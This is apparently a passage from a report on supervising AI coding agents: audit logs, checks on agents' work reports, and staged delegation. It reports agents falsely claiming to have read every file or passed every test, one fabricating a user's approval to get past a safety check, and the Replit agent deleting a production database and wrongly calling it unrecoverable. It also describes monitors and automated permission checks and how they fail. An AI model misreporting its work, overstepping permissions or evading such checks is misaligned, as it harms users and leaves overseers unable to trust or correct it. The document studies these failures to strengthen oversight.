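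The harness can reduce the risk by redacting card numbers and access keys, replacing them with placeholders before it writes an entry. Replacing a card number with its ordinary hash is not enough, because an attacker could hash every possible card number and look for a match. Redaction can also remove evidence. If the harness hid every amount of money, nobody could find the rounding fault in the log.

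Limiting access preserves the evidence while restricting who can read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry separately and keep only digests and basic details in the chain. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can check that those entries belong to the chain without reading the rest. The protection depends on the company's cooperation, because anyone with the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

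Different people also need different parts of the log. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that developers should see the full trajectory, while an affected customer may need only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected. If these views use the same identifier for the action, an engineer can trace a customer's complaint about a fee to the right entry.

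Retention rules limit how long the sensitive contents exist. In the encrypted design, the company can destroy the keys and leave the chain intact, which makes the contents unreadable while the digests still match. The company has to destroy or replace the batch key, because anyone who has it can recalculate the keys for individual entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies data-protection law.

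The payments company also has to consider how long a fault could go unnoticed when deciding how long to keep logs. If its accountants compare fees with contracts every three months and the company deletes log contents after 30 days, the engineer may learn about the rounding fault after the evidence is gone. A summary is a poor substitute because its writer would have had to know that the line about rounding mattered.

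## Checking the agent's report against its log

The engineer who arrives in the morning will probably read the agent's final message, not the several hundred log entries behind it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that such a report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. Agents that resume a long task in a new session also depend on it. If the payments agent writes that behaviour is unchanged, an agent working on the code next month may find that sentence in its notes and base further work on it.

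### What counts as overclaiming

An agent overclaims when it reports an action or a level of completion that its trajectory contradicts. For example, it may report running the full test suite when the trajectory shows that it ran only one folder of tests. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* because it requires no judgement about what the agent intended.

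An agent can fail without overclaiming if it abandons the upgrade and says so, and it can overclaim after succeeding if it reports tests it never ran. Hallucination usually means a false statement about the world or a supplied text, so it has to be checked against a reliable source or that text. Checking an overclaim requires only the record of the agent's own actions. Deception requires an intention to mislead, which a log can rarely establish. An agent that lied about which files it had opened would be overclaiming, but so would one that had lost track of them.

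An agent that switches off two failing tests is reward hacking, and if it then reports that every test passed, it is also overclaiming. A claim such as "I read all 23 files" is true or false of a single run, but an agent's stated confidence is a forecast, which a team can judge only over many runs.

### OverclaimBench

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, gives agents long reading tasks that they can finish. The researchers put no pressure on the agents to cheat, and each task's files fit into the context of every commercial model they tested. Each task contains one to four planted defects.

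| Task | Files | Example of a planted defect |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of a cloud configuration | 100 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
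| Sprint plan from a team's backlog | 519 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The agent had to write a one-page brief and state how it scoped its review. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' harnesses and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, with 20 runs per model on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure what an agent read, the researchers find every line that appears in only one file. A file counts as touched once any of its unique lines appears in a tool result, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed many files at once. Seeing only the file's name does not count, but a subagent's reading does. If `fees.py` had 150 unique lines, a search that printed one of them would be enough.

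When a run leaves files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compares the agent's final message and brief with the list of those files. It then decides whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything.

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
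| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the user, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unread files. In one run, Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of the 221 files in the payments service and wrote that it had read all of them, "not a sample". One of the files it skipped contained a planted defect. Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of 240 proofs and reported reading every one in full. In a more honest run, Opus 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

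The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports made false claims rather than leaving out the unfinished work. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 10% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the unfinished work in 66%.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, but they did not test this. They note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

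The lenient definition of reading makes the results look better than they are. The agent read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of their lines, and its claim to have read every proof did not count as an overclaim.

Other design choices probably make the rates higher than a team would see in ordinary coding. The researchers used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the benchmark harder on that model. The tasks call for a complete review, but an agent upgrading a library has no reason to read every file in the repository, and it would mislead nobody if it read only the relevant files and did not mention the rest. The explicit false claims, which appeared in 35.9% of all runs, are therefore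 stronger evidence than the failures to mention unread files.

When the researchers had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Where its verdicts differed, most of the differences were about whether the agent had made a false claim or only stayed silent, which does not affect the 80.4% figure.

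### Missed defects and delegation

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted incomplete coverage missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. The misses came mainly from unread lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. A false claim of full coverage does harm afterwards by giving the user no reason to look again.

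In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Still, the share of all runs with misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%, because far fewer runs were incomplete. A team would be better off requiring subagents on such tasks, but that is no reason to trust the reports more. The main agent may repeat what its subagents tell it. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without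 verifying them.

### Reports from real sessions

Benchmarks cannot show how often agents misreport their work in everyday use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying a deployment had succeeded when it had failed. This is not a share of all sessions, and it excludes false reports that the developer never noticed.

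In most episodes of all kinds, the developer lost only effort and trust, partly because a developer was there to object, which isn't the case during an overnight upgrade. The logs show a resolution for 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself.

Complaints became rarer over the study period, but a growing share of them were about inaccurate reports. Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant growth in that share when they looked at command-line agents and editor-based agents separately. Part of the rise may therefore reflect a shift towards command-line agents, which draw a larger share of complaints about inaccurate reports.

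In a study published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues, from Peking University and Microsoft, examined agents' individual claims. Their sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers that also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data. They started with 1,221 of the complaints about inaccurate reports and kept the cases in which the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They could establish what was wrong with 339 claims, which fall into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

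| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after pushing a change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items when the folder holds 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent names one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports a new fix as live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

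An agent that made a false claim had often done real work too. In the first example, the agent had merged the code and passed 225 tests, but the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. An engineer who looked only at the test results would have accepted the report.

These cases cannot show how common false reports are, because each was included only if a user noticed the error and the agent admitted it. To estimate the rate, Yang and colleagues checked the claims in a separate random sample of 435 reports against the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. The margin of sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points either way.

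Besides overclaiming, the rate includes mistaken explanations and claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. It may still be too low, because the researchers did not count claims they could not resolve. All the sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs. These developers are probably early adopters working on public code, so the payments company should expect a different rate in its own repository.

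After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). The study did not measure how long users spent. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

### Detecting false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and check each one against the records of the run. Its instructions draw on the four categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

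Their main score is macro-F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of false or unsupported claims that the detector finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
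| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |

The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply that about 484 of them were unfaithful. FaithDetector found about 421 of these and raised about 42 false alarms. The simple question found about 289 and raised about 78.

A one-sentence question is an easy baseline to beat. The same researchers developed the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, so the detector may overlook the same things they did. Some of its false alarms occur because it requires too much proof. In one case, it rejected a claim that installing packages had created a file, because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed. The researchers had accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file. They also warn that developers who train agents against an imperfect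 detector may teach the agents to evade it.

### What model developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes two measurements of false reporting. In the first, a classifier flagged training episodes in which the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. These made up 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 in the same environments. In the second, a model tested Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored the results. Mythos 5.1 made false claims of task completion less often than earlier models did. But Anthropic says this audit has limited coverage of very long runs and of several agents working together, and an overnight upgrade could involve both.

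The published rates differ so widely mainly because they count different things:

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Runs on long review tasks with a false claim of full coverage | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' complaints that involve an inaccurate report | 22.58% |
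| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1's training episodes with a clearly false final report | 0.18% |

Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably misses many others. The classifier covers all kinds of training episodes, while OverclaimBench concentrates on tasks that encourage an agent to stop early. A team that wants a rate for its own agent has to sample that agent's reports.

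Anthropic also monitors how its staff use the model, and found rare cases in which the model made a false statement to a safety check. In one of them, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A merge tool that requires approval should therefore check the engineer's own messages for it rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

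### Checking one report

A person or a model can check a report by splitting it into claims, finding the log entry that bears on each claim, and marking the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. Suppose the payments agent's final message reads: "I checked all 23 files that use the library. All tests pass and behaviour is unchanged. The tested change is now on main." The message and the log entries are invented, and most of the entries come from the example in the previous section.

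| Claim | Evidence in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checked all 23 files | Entry 12 lists 23 file names, but tool results contain text from only 21 of the files | Contradicted |
| All tests pass | Entry 203 shows 412 passed and 2 skipped | Contradicted |
| Behaviour is unchanged | No entry compares old and new charges, and the release notes in entry 31 mention a change in rounding | Unresolved |
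| The tested change is on main | Entries 203 and 205 both name commit `5e2a` | Supported |

The evidence has to be about the same thing as the claim. Yang and colleagues suggest checking whether a result belongs to the named file and version, and which conditions the test covered.

The third claim is unresolved because the log does not show whether any customer pays a fee that ends in half a cent. Comparing charges on past transactions would resolve it. An accurate report would have read: "I checked 21 of 23 files and merged commit `5e2a`. 412 tests passed and 2 did not run. I have not compared charges before and after the upgrade."

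The agent writes its final message after the merge, so checking that message cannot prevent a bad merge. The team could instead have the agent submit its report first and make the merge tool wait until the check is finished.

### What the check misses

Checking only the report's claims cannot reveal what the report omits. In one OverclaimBench run, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the report omitted that the agent had not read 85 of them. The checker therefore also has to go through the engineer's instruction and check whether the log shows each part of the work. It should then search the log for failures and skipped tests that are missing from the report.

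A report can be accurate even when the work is faulty. If the payments agent had written only that 412 tests passed and that it had merged the tested commit, the log would support both claims, but the service would still charge the wrong fees.

The log can show that a text reached the model, but not that the model examined it properly. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs it restated the incorrect step correctly and then certified the proof. They suggest that the model was recalling a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. The payments agent could truthfully report that it had read the release notes, yet describe the rounding rule it expected instead of the one they state.

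The verdicts also depend on the accuracy of the log, which may contain false entries. Even with accurate records, FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so a team that merged code whenever the tool flagged nothing would still accept some false reports.

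## Deciding which work can go unsupervised

A team can stop reviewing one class of its agent's tasks and keep reviewing the rest. For each class, it has to compare the time reviewers would save with the harm from faults that would then go unnoticed.

### The break-even rule

Let *T* be the review time saved on each accepted change, *w* the share of accepted changes that are wrong, and *L* the average cost of an undetected error, measured in the same units as *T*. Dropping review pays if

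*T* > *w* × *L*.

Suppose an engineer takes 20 minutes to review an upgrade, and 5% of the upgrades that pass the tests are wrong. The engineer then spends an average of 20 / 0.05 = 400 minutes on review for each wrong upgrade. If finding and repairing a wrong upgrade later would take less than that on average, counting any loss to customers as equivalent time, the company saves time by not reviewing.

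Harder work raises *w* even if the tests stay the same. In the earlier example of imperfect tests, *w* rose from 5% to 46%, which would lower the break-even point from 400 minutes to 44. The same team could sensibly stop reviewing easy upgrades but keep reviewing hard ones.

The team also has to estimate *w* from a sample. If engineers check 100 accepted upgrades and find 5 wrong, the true share could be from about 1.6% to 11.3%. That puts the break-even point between 3 and 20 hours, and a cautious team would use 3.

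This simple version assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only a share *c*, review prevents that share of the loss, and the condition becomes *T* > *c* × *w* × *L*. The break-even loss rises to 500 minutes if reviewers catch 80% of faults, and to 2,000 if they catch 20%. The case for dropping review is therefore stronger when reviewers miss more faults, although the team could also try to improve the review.

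### Rare, severe errors

The rule works badly when a few errors take far longer to repair than the rest. Suppose one upgrade in 10,000 destroys data that takes 10,000 hours of staff time to rebuild. That adds an average of 60 minutes of repair time per upgrade, three times the review time saved. A team that had seen only ordinary faults, say 5% of upgrades needing 200 minutes of repair each, would estimate an average of 10 minutes per upgrade and stop reviewing.

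Testing can't settle whether an agent can safely run monthly upgrades unsupervised. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without one, and 30,000 monthly upgrades would take 2,500 years. Jarmak likewise would not widen an agent's authority for any action whose worst failures are too rare to measure locally, even if every result so far had been good.

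An average also treats one enormous loss as equal to many small ones. A company can absorb an extra hour per upgrade, but it may not survive losing its customer database. Aviation regulators set a separate limit on disasters for this reason. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and they treat any decline in an agent's safety scores as a violation that higher accuracy can't offset.

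Completion rates are little help in finding dangerous behaviour. Jarmak describes a benchmark of 328 tasks with planted risks, on which agents did something unsafe in 68% of 6,560 runs. In nearly all of the unsafe runs, the agent also completed the task, so a grader that checked only the finished task would have passed most of them. Because the risks were planted, the 68% figure is much higher than a team should expect in ordinary work.

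### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the code. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, Dhaka Stream reports.

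The agent told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. But according to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and a one-click restore. An engineer in the same position should check the backups before believing the agent.

The agent could destroy the database because it had write permission, no matter how often it had succeeded before. Lemkin's instruction did not remove that permission. Masad wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", a standard that applies to the agent's permissions rather than to the model.

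A worse case shows why the location of the backups matters. Jarmak cites a developer's account from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The company could not recover its backups, because the agent's credentials gave access to them as well as the database. This is one person's report, but any team can check whether its own agent has the same access.

### Limiting what one mistake can do

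Jarmak recommends giving agents broad read access but limited write access. By default an agent can only read. When it needs to change something, it receives temporary permission for one kind of change to one target. The agent should have no way to delete backups or shorten how long the company keeps them, even indirectly, for example by taking on an administrator's role.

The team should then test these limits by trying the actions and checking that the system refuses the forbidden one, allows the permitted one, and still blocks similar destructive ones. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions for human approval, but an audit found that some scripts skipped that approval when a component was missing.

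The payments agent needs permission to merge into one repository, but it doesn't need access to the customer database. Withholding that access would prevent a repeat of the Replit deletion, but not the rounding fault, because an ordinary merge can introduce it. To limit the damage from that fault, the company could send only 1% of charges through the new version on the first night. The accountants could then compare those charges with the old version's before the company sends more through.

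A person has to approve an action beforehand if nobody can reverse it. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". Only 6 of the 63 public documents they examined clearly showed where an agent's checkpoints were.

Such limits make the break-even rule usable again because they cap the damage the worst error can do. They are based on engineering judgement. Jarmak found incident reports and accounts from individual organisations to support them, but no controlled comparison.

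### A staged release

Suppose the payments company also makes about 100 small updates a month to tools that only its developers use, such as code formatters. Reviewing one takes 10 minutes, and a bad one costs 200 minutes to fix, so the company can tolerate faults in up to 5% of accepted updates. To show that the share is below 5%, it needs about 60 checked updates with no fault, or about 95 with one. It could release the agent in four stages:

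| Stage | Human checking | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow runs | The agent works on a copy, and engineers compare its update with their own | 60 updates with no fault, or 95 with one |
| Full review | A person reads every update before it merges | The same, counting faults that appear within a month of merging |
| Sampled review | A person reads a random 20% before they merge | The same, counting only the sampled updates |
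| Unsupervised | A person reads a random 5% after they merge | |

The agent would return to full review after two faults in its last 95 checked updates, because the record would no longer support the 5% limit. It would return immediately after a single serious violation, such as disabling a test or using a credential it was not given.

These conditions are strict enough that an agent that gets only 1% of updates wrong has a 45% chance of at least one fault in its first 60, so the team should expect to extend some stages to 95 updates. Sampling is also slow to detect a small decline. A month's sample of 20 would almost certainly include a faulty update if the share of faulty updates jumped to 20%, but the chance would be 64% if the share rose to 5%.

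Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which an automated check decides whether each of the agent's commands may run. If the check blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. An agent running unattended overnight may have no user to ask, so it should stop instead.

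The company also has to retest whenever the model or harness changes. Sampled review alone would take at least three months here, longer than the gap between some model releases. The company should therefore keep at least 60 past updates as a test set, run each new version on them, and restart at sampled review if that version passes. It also has to recheck any automated reviewer, since one calibrated on older models may misjudge newer ones.

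Each class of action needs its own record. In Jarmak's example, hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace access credentials. The record should include proposals that reviewers rejected or corrected, and those that timed out. If a reviewer approves every database query but only after correcting which database it targets, the approval rate is 100%, even though the agent would query the wrong database when working alone.

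Jarmak also proposes always requiring human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage, however good the agent's record. Upgrades to the payments library should also get full review, because collecting even 60 results would take five years.

The bounds of 60 and 95 follow from probability theory, provided the checked updates resemble future ones and the reviewers recognise faults. The number of stages and the sampling rates are matters of judgement. Jarmak bases the gradual approach on one practitioner's article and one controlled study, which found that people hesitated to automate more when they did not understand what the agent was doing. Neither source showed that releasing agents in stages prevents failures. The practitioner suggests promoting an agent once reviewers approve about 95% of its proposals without changes, but gives no measurements to support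 that figure. An agent with 19 such approvals out of 20 would qualify, though its true approval rate could be as low as 75%.

The evidence about which changes to review is slightly better. Jarmak cites an experiment in which having people review only the cases flagged by an automated monitor raised detection by about 15% over having them review everything, with false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. The experiment tested secretly misbehaving agents, not code review. A team could review flagged cases in addition to its random sample, but it would still need the random sample, because only those cases give an unbiased estimate of *w*.

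### How much people delegate, and how good the work is

Developers already let agents work alone, mostly for short stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

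New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which an engineer can't do when the agent runs unattended overnight.

Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million tool calls made through its API, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an overnight run of 300 calls would include two or three irreversible ones. A library upgrade may include none, since it consists mostly of reading and editing files.

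Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic's own staff, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These results partly support the conclusion, but a doubled success rate can still be too low for unsupervised work.

Tests on paid work measure quality more directly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and web development. The Decoder reports that it includes 240 projects worth $144,000. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

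In October 2025 the best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Part of that rise may come from a better harness, in which a second agent criticised each piece of work before submission. That November, Anthropic announced 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Progress has been very fast, but 59% of the projects still fell short. A client who skipped a 20-minute review would save time on average only if a bad result took less than 34 minutes to fix. The projects are also a poor guide to library upgrades, because many involve visual design and few have tests that could filter out bad work.

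The index also shows how an automated reviewer can go wrong when models change. The Center for AI Safety calibrated a model judge to match human verdicts on older agents, then used it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model. A judge would notice the substitution only by opening the 3D model.

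Epoch AI, a research group, judges models' work by the standard it expects of its own employees, which is that the work could be handed in unchanged. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported a top average of 65%, and no model met the standard on any task in that test either.

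The October round had only 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Like the Remote Labor Index, these tests can't provide a value of *w* for a library upgrade, but they do show that a team shouldn't infer *w* from a model's benchmark scores.

### Why production figures can rise without reliability

Once an agent is in use, a team can easily measure the share of its changes that people merge. That share can rise even if the agent stays the same, because people give it easier tasks. If reviewers merge 90% of its easy changes and 50% of its hard ones, an even mix gives a merge rate of 70%. When engineers keep more of the hard tasks for themselves, so that four in five of the agent's changes are easy, the rate rises to 82%.

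Less careful review has the same effect and is more dangerous. In both cases in the table below, 80% of the agent's work is correct, and reviewers accept all the correct work.

| | Careful reviewers | Hurried reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong work they catch | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all work they accept | 84% | 96% |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 5% | 17% |

A manager who saw only the acceptance rate would conclude that the agent had improved.

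People become less careful as they review more requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command, though they reject 39% of plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

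Run length is even harder to interpret. Longer runs may mean that users trust the agent with harder work, or that the agent is slow or stuck. Subagents and faster models shorten runs without making the agent less autonomous. Counts of finished work are also hard to interpret. InfoQ reported that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, but Jarmak notes that this figure doesn't measure how closely anyone reads them.

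A team can correct for easier tasks by giving the agent the same set of tasks every few months. To measure how careful its reviewers are, it can plant faults among the changes they read, as the vendor did with commands. It should also track how many merged changes engineers later reverse. Jarmak would not promote an agent whose approvals and reversals were both rising.

### Arguments for and against delegating more now

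Supporters of wider delegation can point out that the human review it would replace is often poor. In the same experiment, testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89%. The testers caught only 6 commands that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

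Review is also slow. Among business customers, users of the automated mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Waiting for review can also do harm, for instance by delaying a security fix. If reviewers catch very little, the company spends 20 minutes per upgrade on review that provides almost no protection.

Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison has weaknesses. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a destroyed file would have done them no harm. The flagged sessions came from users who had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The extra pull requests could come from users who were already more productive. Even after Anthropic strengthened the automated check, it missed 7% of the attacks that an outside firm had designed to defeat it.

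Approving commands is a different job from reviewing finished code. The automated check screens for destructive or irreversible actions and for data leaving the company, so it would probably allow an edit to `fees.py` that changes how the service rounds half a cent. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve hundreds of commands, but it didn't measure whether an engineer reading the finished upgrade would notice the rounding change. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

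Opponents of wider delegation also worry that reviewers will lose their skills. Jarmak cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument, from industrial process control, that operators who handle only rare emergencies lose the everyday practice they need to recognise one. Nobody has measured this effect in engineers who review coding agents' work. If it occurs, an engineer who has not read an upgrade for a year will be slower to find the fault when customers complain. Random sampling would help here too, since engineers would read ordinary changes as well as suspicious ones.

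The payments company could reasonably stop approving commands one at a time now, and stop reviewing updates to developer tools once the agent has passed the stages. Neither step would justify letting the agent merge changes to the fee calculation without human review.
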